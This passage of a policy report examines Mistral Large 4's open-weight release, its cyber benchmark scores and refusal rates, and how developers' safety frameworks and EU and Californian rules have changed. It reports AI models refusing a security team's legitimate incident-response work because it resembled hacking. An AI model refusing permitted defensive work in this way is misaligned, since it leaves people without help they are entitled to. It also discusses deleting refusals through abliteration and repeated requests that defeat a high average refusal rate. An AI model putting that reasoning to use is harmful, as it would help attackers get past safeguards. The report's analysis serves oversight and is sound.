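An attacker needs only the first step, triggering the bug. If the preview managed both steps in 82% of cases, it must have triggered the bug in at least 82%. But an input that crashes a program is not yet a working attack, because turning a crash into control of someone's computer takes further skill, which this test does not measure.

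The 82% was the highest score of any model, but it partly reflects the model's willingness to do the task. Mistral itself pointed out that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused, so the result doesn't show that Mistral's model is more capable than either of them.

The 93% score on Cybench corresponds to about 37 of the 40 exercises. With so few left to solve, the test can no longer measure the limits of the model's ability.

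Among open-weight models, the released version is strong but not clearly the best. The table combines the charts Mistral published alongside the weights. A dash means no figure is given.

| Model | Cyber Index | CyberGym-E2E | Malicious cyber requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% | 76% | – |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 56% | 79% | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | 51% | 79% | 97% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 50% | 74% | – |
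| Kimi K3 | 41% | – | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 36% | 29% | 87% |

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, called Mistral Large 4 "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular" (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). The model shares first place on CyberGym-E2E, which gives the claim some support, but it comes third on the index as a whole in Mistral's own chart, six points behind DeepSeek's model.

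### The safety evidence that came with the weights

The most specific safety figure in the release is the refusal rate. In Mistral's tests, the model refused an average of 96.6% of the cyber-related prompts from three public collections of harmful requests (JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm), up from about 95% for the preview. No other open model that Mistral tested had a higher rate. Mistral deserves some credit for improving the rate while also making the model more capable.

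The figure describes how the model responds to a fairly unpersistent user. Suppose someone makes 20 different malicious requests and each has a 96.6% chance of refusal, independently of the others. The chance of at least one answer is

1 − 0.966²⁰ ≈ 50%.

Real requests are not independent, since a model may fail repeatedly on one kind of request and never on another. The calculation still shows why a determined person can have a good chance of success even when the average is high.

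The model also seems unlikely to refuse attackers reliably if it helps defenders freely. Both may ask it to reproduce a flaw in the same program, and it usually cannot check who has permission. It could have a high refusal rate on openly malicious prompts and still help an attacker who claims to be testing his own software.

Abliteration, the technique for deleting refusals described in an earlier section, matters more than either point. A figure for the released weights after abliteration would be far more informative, but Mistral does not appear to have published one. Mistral must have known about the problem, because eleven days after releasing the weights it signed the Paris Call, which mentions abliteration by name.

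The second kind of evidence came from security companies. Mistral quotes Booz Allen, an American defence and technology contractor, which found that the model matched other leading cyber models in the share of real flaws it detected in source code, at an attractive cost. Booz Allen was independent enough for this to be credible support for Mistral's claim that the model is useful. But it was testing a tool it might use for clients, and its result doesn't show how much the model would help an unskilled attacker.

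Mistral does not appear to have published test results for the other dangers in the Code of Practice, including whether the model helps people make biological or chemical weapons, deceives its developers or evades control. Nor has it announced a risk tier for the model or named an outside body that examined it for these dangers. It may have done some of this work and kept it private. The gap is largest for biology, because none of the testers Mistral described had an obvious reason to look for an alarming biological ability, while Mistral could argue that its cyber partners would have noticed an alarming cyber one.

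Mistral had promised in the preview to share more about the model's architecture, benchmarks and later training as the release approached. Those details would help engineers but would not replace a safety report. The day after the release, LeMagIT concluded that publishing the weights had revealed little about the model's strengths and weaknesses.

The licence could not have filled the gap either. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that three days into the preview, Mistral's documentation still listed the licence as "Coming soon", whereas the model's predecessor had an Apache 2.0 licence. A stricter licence could have forbidden cyberattacks and given Mistral grounds to sue a company that broke the terms, but it would not deter criminals or foreign intelligence services, who are already breaking more serious laws.

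### The model's position under the AI Act

Mistral's legal duties depend mainly on whether the model used more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, as the estimates in the section on the Act showed. The three extra weeks make it slightly more likely that the model passed this threshold. At the speed assumed in that section, the whole cluster would have added about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, or 60% of the threshold. The actual addition was probably much smaller, because Mistral was serving the preview from the same infrastructure and reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently.

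Mistral's duties under the Act depend on whether the model crossed the threshold or the Commission has designated it. If neither happened, the Act did not require Mistral to test for weapons or cyber risks, and its published record, though thin, would be legal.

If the model crossed the threshold, Mistral had to assess those risks and, as a signatory of the Code, send the AI Office a framework and a report on the model. Mistral could have done all this without telling the public.

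As far as is known, Mistral has not said publicly which case applies, and neither the AI Office nor a French authority has commented on the release. The AI Office may have stayed silent because it examined the model and found nothing alarming, or because it was busy with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose incidents had already happened.

The French position is more awkward. If French agencies were among the state authorities that tested the model, they could have objected before the release, but their government also wanted the release to succeed. A short public statement of who tested the model and for what would help separate the state's role as tester from its role as supporter, and it need not reveal anything useful to an attacker.

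### The case for releasing the weights

Mistral argues that defenders need a capable model that does not refuse legitimate work and that nobody can take away from them. Refusals and loss of access are both real problems, and Nolan gives an example of each from the months before the release.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. Hugging Face's security team tried to respond with Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work because it resembled hacking, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. During an attack, defenders do not have days to persuade a supplier to relax its filters.

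In June, an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks. A European bank that relied on them would have lost access through no fault of its own. Stock told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and health care worry most about this kind of interruption, and that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access".

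However, the Hugging Face episode also shows that defenders already had a capable open model. Mistral added a European one. Stock said it was preferable to Chinese models because China might restrict exports in future and because a developer could have trained a model to leak a company's secrets. The first reason applies only to later versions, since by his own argument nobody can cut off weights that people have already downloaded. The second is more serious. A ministry that handles classified information may refuse to use a Chinese model whatever its test scores, and Mistral Large 4 may be the best alternative it can run on its own machines.

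### The case against

The Russian news site SecurityLab raised the objection in its headline about the release, which described a model for defence that people can also use for attacks. Attackers get the same weights as defenders, and no company can cut off their access.

The hardware is not much of an obstacle. Mistral also released a compressed version that runs on four of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips. If each chip rents for $5 an hour, running the model continuously for a week costs about $3,400. A criminal group could easily afford that, though a teenager could not.

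Slow repairs also favour attackers, at least for a while. When a model finds a flaw in a widely used program, the maintainers have to fix it and thousands of organisations have to install the fix. An attacker who finds the same flaw can use it against whichever organisation is slowest. Defenders gain more over time if they search their software first, so several weeks of exclusive access would be valuable to them, and the preview gave them about three weeks.

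The best reply to this objection is that attackers gained little from the release. When Mistral published its weights, DeepSeek and MiMo already had models that scored higher on the cyber index. Criminals do not share a French ministry's doubts about Chinese software, so the release probably helped cautious defenders more than it helped attackers. This is a good argument, but it is awkward for Mistral to make while advertising the best open model for cybersecurity, because the argument weakens as that claim gets closer to the truth.

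Another problem with the argument is that small increases add up. Each developer can say that its release adds little to what attackers can already do with the last open one. If all of them do so, attackers' capabilities keep growing, though nobody decides that the total increase is acceptable. The argument also fails for a developer that overtakes the rest, because attackers would have no comparable model to use instead.

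### What has happened since the release

The evidence covers only about five weeks, from 29 October to early December, which is too short a period to settle the dispute. Stanciuc describes how some customers already use the model for automated penetration testing, in which agents probe a company's own applications for weaknesses and report them. This use and Artificial Analysis' scores make it believable that the model is useful to defenders, as Mistral claims. No one has yet published a count of the flaws that defenders have found and repaired with it, which would be the most convincing measure.

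Nobody appears to have publicly linked an attack to the model. That is mildly encouraging but weak evidence of safety, because Mistral's logs do not record misuse of downloaded weights, and investigators might need months to trace an attack to the model.

The concern about recall has more support. LeMagIT reported on 30 October that Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms group Orange, planned to test the model in depth. If it finds a serious danger, Mistral cannot recall the copies people already have, so the testing would have been more useful a month earlier.

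Mistral could have met most of the defenders' needs without a public release. During the preview, vetted partners already had a version with fewer refusals. Mistral could then have given them the weights under contract to run on their own machines, so that no government or supplier could switch the model off overnight. The contracts could have required the partners to protect the weights and report misuse.

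This arrangement also has drawbacks. One careless or dishonest customer could leak the weights. Independent researchers, small companies and volunteers who maintain open-source software would probably struggle to get access, even though attackers often exploit the software those volunteers maintain. But Mistral could have started with contracts and published the weights after the testers had finished with the final version. Now that the weights are public, it cannot use contracts to limit who has them.

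## How safety frameworks changed at developers already at the frontier

G42 has promised to pause work on a model it cannot secure, but it has never been close enough to the frontier for keeping that promise to require much sacrifice. Mistral has published no comparable promise. The best evidence of how these two companies might behave at the frontier comes from the companies that wrote safety frameworks early and then had to compete there.

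Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a framework in 2023 or 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since weakened what they said about stopping, while OpenAI kept most of its promise and added an exception. Some of these companies have held models back when their frameworks did not clearly require it.

### The promise to stop

| Developer | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
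| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safety measures fall behind | July 2026: delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps | April 2026: release a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI | December 2023: no release above "medium" risk and no further development above "high" risk, after safeguards | April 2025: no release of a model with "High" capability until safeguards are sufficient, and safeguards during development at "Critical" |

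Anthropic's safety policy has changed most clearly. The original policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place.

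Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In version 3.1 (2026), it says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, still contains two promises to delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are as good.

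Neither promise covers the most likely situation. If three companies were a few months apart and only two of them were careful, Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would be safe, so neither promise would require it to delay. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in such cases.

Google DeepMind's original wording was weaker. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". More precise testing counted as an additional protocol, so the company could have met this commitment without pausing deployment or development. Version 3.1 of the framework omits the quoted sentence. Google DeepMind still requires an internal body to find the remaining risk acceptable before release, but it can continue developing a model before the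 safeguards against misuse are finished, as long as the model's security is adequate.

OpenAI changed the form of its commitment more than the substance. Under version 2 of its framework, as quoted by METR, OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and like the other developers, it decides for itself what is sufficient.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

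Anthropic argues that one company's pause may not make the world safer, because if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation were behind the decision.

This is a serious argument, and it would have been just as strong in 2023. Anthropic also acknowledged in version 3.1 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

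The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but accepted that it was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise. A critic replied in the *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discussion that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise from the start if it meant one. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

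The right to revise the policy was in the text, but a reader who relied on the main promise would have been badly misled about how long that promise would last. G42's framework also makes a firm promise that the company's own executives can rewrite.

### Clauses about what rivals do

All four frameworks compared here, including Meta's, give some weight to what other companies have released. The reasoning, also used to defend Mistral's open-weight release, is that one more model adds little to what attackers already have.

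- **Google DeepMind** may take into account whether another public model has the same dangerous capability and weaker protection. It may also judge its security adequate if it matches what other companies use for similar models.
- **OpenAI** added a clause in April 2025 that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.
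- **Anthropic** may argue that its models add little to the risk that other models already pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.
- **Meta** builds the comparison into its thresholds, which depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Once a rival's model can do the same, Meta's is no longer unique.

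If two companies may each relax to the other's level, one lapse can lower the standard for both. OpenAI's conditions protect best against this because they require it to stay above its rival's level. Google DeepMind's clause sets no such minimum, and the company does not promise to announce when it has relied on a comparison with rivals.

Google DeepMind lists rivals' models as a factor when it judges safeguards against misuse, but not when it judges safeguards for models that speed up AI research. That makes sense, because the existence of a rival's model does not make a deceptive model any safer to use inside Google.

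### A threshold that moved as models approached it

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to tell a clarification from a retreat.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Found Claude Opus 4.6 below the old threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was getting harder |
| 24 February | Replaced the whole policy |
| 2 April | Specified that AI must double the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers |
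| 8 July | Excluded cases in which AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes |
| 10 November | Declared that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models |

The April definition works as follows. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much compute and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one:

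9 × 9 = 81 times.

Doubling researchers' productivity would usually achieve less than this, so Anthropic chose the reading that is harder to reach.

The July change narrowed the threshold again. If AI research tools kept progress at its usual pace when it would otherwise have fallen to half that, the tools would have doubled the pace. This could have met the April definition, but it does not meet the July one. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is not good evidence of that.

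The timing invites suspicion. METR, which reviewed the matter with access to unpublished data, concluded in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the second change. It calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In the example above, that would be a gain of

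9^1.97 ≈ 76 times,

just short of 81. Yet most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it, and METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Anthropic then declared the threshold met in November, when it could probably have waited. Its policy allows it to act on expectations as well as observations, and it used that provision against its own short-term interest, which a company that only wanted to avoid the threshold would not have done.

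In 2024, Google DeepMind's first threshold for AI research was a model that "could" significantly speed up research, with a threefold gain in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example. In version 3.1 of its framework, the threshold is a model that "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, with no example figure. This means the threshold may not be reached until the acceleration has happened. The framework also no longer includes the 2024 threshold for a model that could rent computers and run copies of itself.

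### Late and missing safety reports

Companies have sometimes broken smaller promises about testing and publication. Anthropic (2026) lists its lapses from the policy's first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, partly so that teams would not rush.

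Other lapses limited what the public could learn about new models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish a safety document for it until about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI, as mentioned earlier, released a model without the documentation it had promised.

A report can also be published on time but omit the most useful evidence. In October 2026 METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That reason is believable, and more so the closer a company is to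 the frontier.

### When developers did hold back

In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections, which it calls ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons. The protections included filters against requests for help with weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security requirement so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse through the public product was the greater danger.

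The largest delay came after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, to January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

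Anthropic's six-week training delay is a real sacrifice because, as Amodei puts it, the company and its American rivals are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But the delay is less than half of the 93 days that separated the best open-weight model from the leading closed models in December, so it would not by itself have let a sovereign developer catch up.

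Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026) called the offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The wait is probably inadequate for slowing self-improvement, though Anthropic describes it as an experiment and may extend it.

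These steps are easier to reverse than the old promise was. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes to formalise them, but on 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy. The company could therefore end the waiting period without amending its policy.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September is another case of a developer holding back.

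Google DeepMind has mainly added thresholds to its framework. In 2024 it named deceptive models and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as possible additions, and its 2026 framework covers all of them. The company also added harmful manipulation and a lower tier of thresholds for significant but less severe harm. Version 3.1 strengthened the recommended security for several kinds of dangerous model. G42, by contrast, had apparently adopted none of its own possible additions by May 2026.

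### California turns frameworks into law

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises legal duties. As quoted by METR, it requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The developer must also publish a safety report on each new frontier model by the time of release, so a late report like Google's would break the law. The fine is at most $1 million per violation.

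The state does not set the developer's thresholds, and a company may change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. About eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It keeps its compliance documents for the law separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaching the policy might not break the law.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the EU's Code of Practice, which commits them to proceed only if they find a model's risks acceptable. Anthropic's earlier commitment therefore partly survives in Europe in a text the company cannot rewrite, although Anthropic still makes the first judgment about which risks are acceptable.

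The Californian law would apply to few sovereign developers. Its main duties cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. On the earlier estimates, G42 could cross that compute threshold in about a month, while Mistral would need almost a year. TII might never have enough revenue to qualify, however large its model. California also probably couldn't collect a fine from a developer in Abu Dhabi with no business in the state.

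Congress may yet replace state laws with a federal one. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

### What carries over to G42 and Mistral

Any developer that reached the frontier could use the argument that led Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause. G42 could say that stopping would give the lead to less careful companies, and Abu Dhabi could add that the lead would go to another country. G42's promise to pause development is therefore probably the part of its framework that it is most likely to drop.

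Mistral has published no thresholds, so it has less to weaken. If it writes some, it will probably want a clause about rivals, because it already compares its models with Chinese ones when it defends open release. OpenAI's conditions would be a better template for that clause than Google DeepMind's.

Much of the pressure that kept the American companies fairly honest would be weaker in the Gulf. Anthropic shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, has an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy, and promises not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Former employees can also go to rival laboratories and a large specialist press. G42's employees have fewer of these outlets, and any who spoke out would be criticising a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser.

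The need to inform private investors also encouraged disclosure. Anthropic reported in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its research threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website. Companies that sell shares to the public must describe their risks, and misleading investors can be expensive. HUMAIN may face a similar duty if it goes ahead with a listing, but TII has no investors to inform.

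Those investors also press for faster releases. The Straits Times linked Anthropic's short waiting period to investors' demand for new models. A state-backed developer could wait longer because its owner does not need immediate sales, and a government that took the danger seriously could order a training run stopped. The American examples do not show how often a government would do that to its own model.

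## The commitments compared if sovereign developers gained frontier share

No government has yet had to decide whether to stop a frontier model it owns. A government could face that decision if private funding for the American laboratories fell sharply, state-backed programmes kept spending, and G42, HUMAIN or Mistral built models at or near the frontier.

The slump may already have started. Oman Observer's *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026) dates the peak of Wall Street's AI boom to early October and reports that opinion is divided on whether the bubble has burst. Companies had not cut their spending by November, when Asharq Al-Awsat's *Big-Ticket Tech Deals Need to Keep Pace with AI Boom* (2026) put the year's likely total above $730 billion. Stanciuc's *Mubadala CEO* (2026) reports that Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala and sits on G42's board, expects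 an AI winter but thinks it "could be a nice pleasant winter".

### What the scenario requires

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that a group of countries such as the EU, Canada and Australia would need about $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier laboratory. Leicht disclaims expertise in chips and expects the figures to be right only to within an order of magnitude.

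| Need | Leicht's estimate | What sovereign developers have or plan |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $500 billion | Mistral raised €3 billion in its latest round |
| Chips | 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell class | Mistral trained on 3,800, G42 got a licence for up to 35,000, and HUMAIN planned to buy 600,000 |
| Power | 5–6 gigawatts | Mistral's cluster uses 10 megawatts, and Stargate UAE has finished 200 |

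The figure for Mistral's cluster comes from Nolan. Leicht also budgets $65 billion for staff, including about 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other technical employees. Most would have to come from the American laboratories, whose staff know unpublished working methods.

A slump would lower the cost of data centres, chips and staff, but even if it halved that cost, the total would still be more than $300 billion. Abu Dhabi could probably raise that more easily than Europe could, since Emirati investments in the United States exceed $1 trillion. But 44% of Mubadala's assets are in North America, and it would have to sell them when prices were low.

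A slump would also slow the leaders, which matters because the frontier is a relative standard. Suppose a developer is 12 months behind at the old pace of progress and keeps to that pace while the leaders slow to half of it. The time it needs to catch up is

12 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 24 months.

If the leaders slow by a fifth, a developer 12 months behind needs 12 ÷ 0.2 = 60 months to catch up. Al Mubarak's pleasant winter would therefore not be enough. The scenario requires a long, deep slump that the sovereign programmes somehow escape.

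Gulf spending might depend partly on how OpenAI and Anthropic fare. MGX, the investment firm founded by Mubadala and G42, owns stakes in both, according to Stanciuc. War is another threat. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain, and Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) treats the attack as a sign that the region's bet on American technology could make it vulnerable. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) is more optimistic. *The Middle East AI Economy is Facing Its First Stress Test*, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, presents state capital as a source of resilience but questions whether governments can sustain long-term investment amid such uncertainty.

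Others may also be better placed to profit from a slump. Bego (2026), in a paper on how defence spending could reshape competition in AI, cites estimates that American companies attracted 75% of the world's venture investment in AI in 2025, and the EU 6%. If the American amount halved and nothing else changed, the EU's share would rise only to

6 ÷ (37.5 + 25) ≈ 10%.

China looks like a more likely winner. About $56 billion of the $98 billion invested in Chinese AI that year came from the government. The best Chinese open-weight models also lead Mistral's on the general index quoted earlier, although Mistral reports a virtual tie with one of them, GLM-5.3, on coding. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) also predicts that China will gain. Its argument about funding does not depend on its assumption that language models had reached a plateau, which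 proved wrong in 2026.

Bego sees an opportunity for smaller countries too, which could buy unused computing capacity cheaply and hire laid-off engineers. The surviving American companies could do the same. In the discussion under *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, one commenter expects a company such as Google to hire the researchers and buy the half-built data centres it wants from failed rivals. The US government might also rescue laboratories it considers strategically important.

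A sovereign developer is unlikely to lead in every area of AI, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that middle powers cannot match the United States or China in all of them. A lead in one dangerous area, such as cybersecurity, would be much easier to achieve and could come much sooner.

### The five questions answered

The table compares the commitments as they stood in early December 2026.

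| Commitment | Main promise or duty | Trigger | Who checks | After a breach | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (G42, TII, Mistral) | Hold back a model whose risk is intolerable | A frontier model reaches the developer's own threshold | The developer | Bad publicity | Each developer, for its thresholds |
| Paris Call (Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Domyn) | Disclose known risks and be able to shut down models it runs | A "frontier model", undefined | Outside evaluators "where appropriate" | Bad publicity | The signatories |
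| G42's framework | Restrict or pause a model without adequate safeguards | A biological or cyber threshold | G42's executives, with a yearly outside review | Internal investigation | G42's executives |
| Microsoft–G42 agreement | Follow "best practices" | None published | The two companies | Unpublished | The two companies |
| American chip conditions (G42, HUMAIN) | Keep chips from unapproved users | Export, transfer or some changes of use | Bureau of Industry and Security | Loss of chips | The US government |
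| EU AI Act (providers on the EU market) | Assess and reduce systemic risks | 10²⁵ FLOP or designation | AI Office | Fine, restriction or recall | EU legislators, and the Commission for the compute figure |
| Code of Practice (Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Domyn) | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Same as the Act | AI Office and outside testers | Loss of the easiest way to show compliance, and the Act's penalties | The AI Office, but signatories can leave |

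At the frontier, Mistral would face a regulator that could examine its model and block its release in Europe, while G42 would face one only if it offered its model there. Otherwise, G42's executives would decide whether to release the model, though Microsoft might object. HUMAIN has signed neither pledge and had no framework on METR's December 2025 list. If it stayed out of Europe, it would clearly be bound only by the chip conditions, whose published terms do not cover dangerous models.

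### An illustration: one model under three texts

In this hypothetical example, a developer wants to publish the weights of a model with the cyber ability that Mistral reports for Mistral Large 4. The model solves 93% of the Cybench exercises and reproduces and patches 82% of the flaws in another test, as the preview did, and it refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, as the released version does.

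Under G42's framework, the developer would first compare the model's scores with those of a model definitively below the cyber threshold. Few models score above 93%, and those that do are probably the ones their developers worry about most. The developer would therefore be unlikely to clear the model this way, and would have to test whether it could break into secured targets.

These tests would delay the release, though G42 sets no minimum length for them. If the model reached the threshold, the developer could not publish the weights and would have to offer a filtered service instead. But the published scores don't show a complete attack, so executives who wanted to release the model could argue that it had not reached the threshold. Other developers have this difficulty too. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in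 Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds can be challenging.

Under the Seoul commitments, the result would depend on the developer. G42 would apply the thresholds in its framework. Mistral has published no thresholds, so it could release the model without visibly crossing one. The lack of a framework would itself break Mistral's commitment, but it would not delay the release.

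**Under the Code of Practice**, the duties would apply if the model had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute or the Commission had designated it. The developer would then have to test it as a realistic attacker would use it, with its refusals removed. Suppose the model succeeds at 82% of harmful tasks when it tries, and tries only when it does not refuse. Its success rate on malicious requests would be

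- with refusals: 0.034 × 82% ≈ 2.8%
- without refusals: 82%

The two tests show how much the conclusion can depend on which version the developer tests, but they use different tasks, so their results are not real estimates of danger. Mistral also found its preview useful for analysing malware, though it had not explicitly trained the model for this, so a careful tester would look beyond the skills the developer intended.

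Outside testers would need about 20 business days with the final version. If the developer finished training on 29 October, as Mistral may have done, this would delay the release to late November. The developer could not skip outside testing by citing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scores higher on the cyber index, because that model is too recent to qualify automatically as a reference and nobody is known to have assessed it under the Code.

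| Text | Delay | What would stop the weights | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's framework | Attack tests of unspecified length | Executives find that the model has reached the cyber threshold | Delay, then either a filtered service or open release |
| Seoul commitments | None fixed | The developer's own threshold | Release, if the developer has no threshold |
| Code of Practice | About four weeks | The developer finds the risk unacceptable | Delay, then release unless the AI Office intervenes |

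None of the three would reliably stop the model. G42's framework imposes the firmest consequence once the developer admits a problem, and the Code gives outsiders the best chance of discovering one. A developer bound by both would be considerably safer than one bound by only one of them, but no sovereign developer is bound by both.

### When the state is owner, customer and supervisor

Governments are becoming owners of AI companies as well as donors. S&P Global (2026) describes a move from passive grants to "active equity participation". A slump would speed this up, since a government that wanted to save a developer could buy its shares cheaply.

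The conflict of interest is clear in Leicht's plan. Each country would appoint a senior official to represent its interests in the project, including safety, and to tell ministers when they were obstructing the project. Leicht wants these officials to be "convinced of the viability of the project". That conviction would help sustain funding, but it is a poor qualification for someone who may have to stop the best model.

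In Abu Dhabi, the people who would use a powerful model, profit from it and supervise it already overlap, because G42's chairman combines these roles. Abu Dhabi could have ordered TII to produce a safety framework at any time, but TII still lacks one. This suggests that owning a developer does not by itself make a government insist on safety work.

Europe has more separation, though this could shrink. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* reports that MGX, a Gulf state investor, has invested in Mistral alongside European public investors. If European investors withdrew in a slump, MGX could increase its stake. The Code's duty to report outside influence on releases would then become one of its most useful provisions, provided the influence took a form Mistral had to report.

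A sovereign model would also be hard to withdraw once it was widely used. Leicht expects that governments might have to push domestic companies towards a sovereign model even when American alternatives were available. Bego calls the extra cost of such choices a "sovereignty premium". Once ministries, banks and hospitals had built their systems on one model, withdrawing it would disrupt them all, and a regulator would need much stronger evidence of danger than before release.

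State ownership also has an advantage, because a public owner does not need quick sales. Leicht similarly argues that a public laboratory could avoid some of the most harmful consumer uses because it would not have to pursue the consumer market. This is a good argument for public money, but the officials who fund the laboratory do not also have to judge its safety.

### Punishing a national champion

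France, Germany and Italy already tried to protect their developers from the AI Act in 2023. Bego attributes the Act's later weakening and delay to member states' worries about would-be European champions. However, the 2026 amendments left the duties on general-purpose models in force, so this pressure has so far affected Mistral's main obligations less than it might have.

Supervision from Brussels helps because the AI Office answers to the Commission, and most member states have much less invested in Mistral's success than France does. Some member states want closer supervision. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. A team at Mistral could see test results before a release instead of relying on the company's report.

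The AI Office's record does not yet show whether it would be strict with a European company. Its toughest measures so far concern OpenAI and Anthropic, and the reasons for its silence on Mistral Large 4 could be innocent or political.

A fine would probably be the easiest penalty to accept politically, because the maximum is small compared with what a frontier developer spends. A blocked release would be harder to accept. If European governments had paid hundreds of billions for a model so they could stop relying on American suppliers, the AI Office would be asking them to go without it and perhaps to keep using those suppliers.

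### Military and internal use

The AI Act's gaps would matter more in a slump because developers would need customers who could still pay. Chatham House expects struggling American companies to seek more defence and security contracts. Sovereign developers would have the same reason to seek them, and their governments would already be shareholders.

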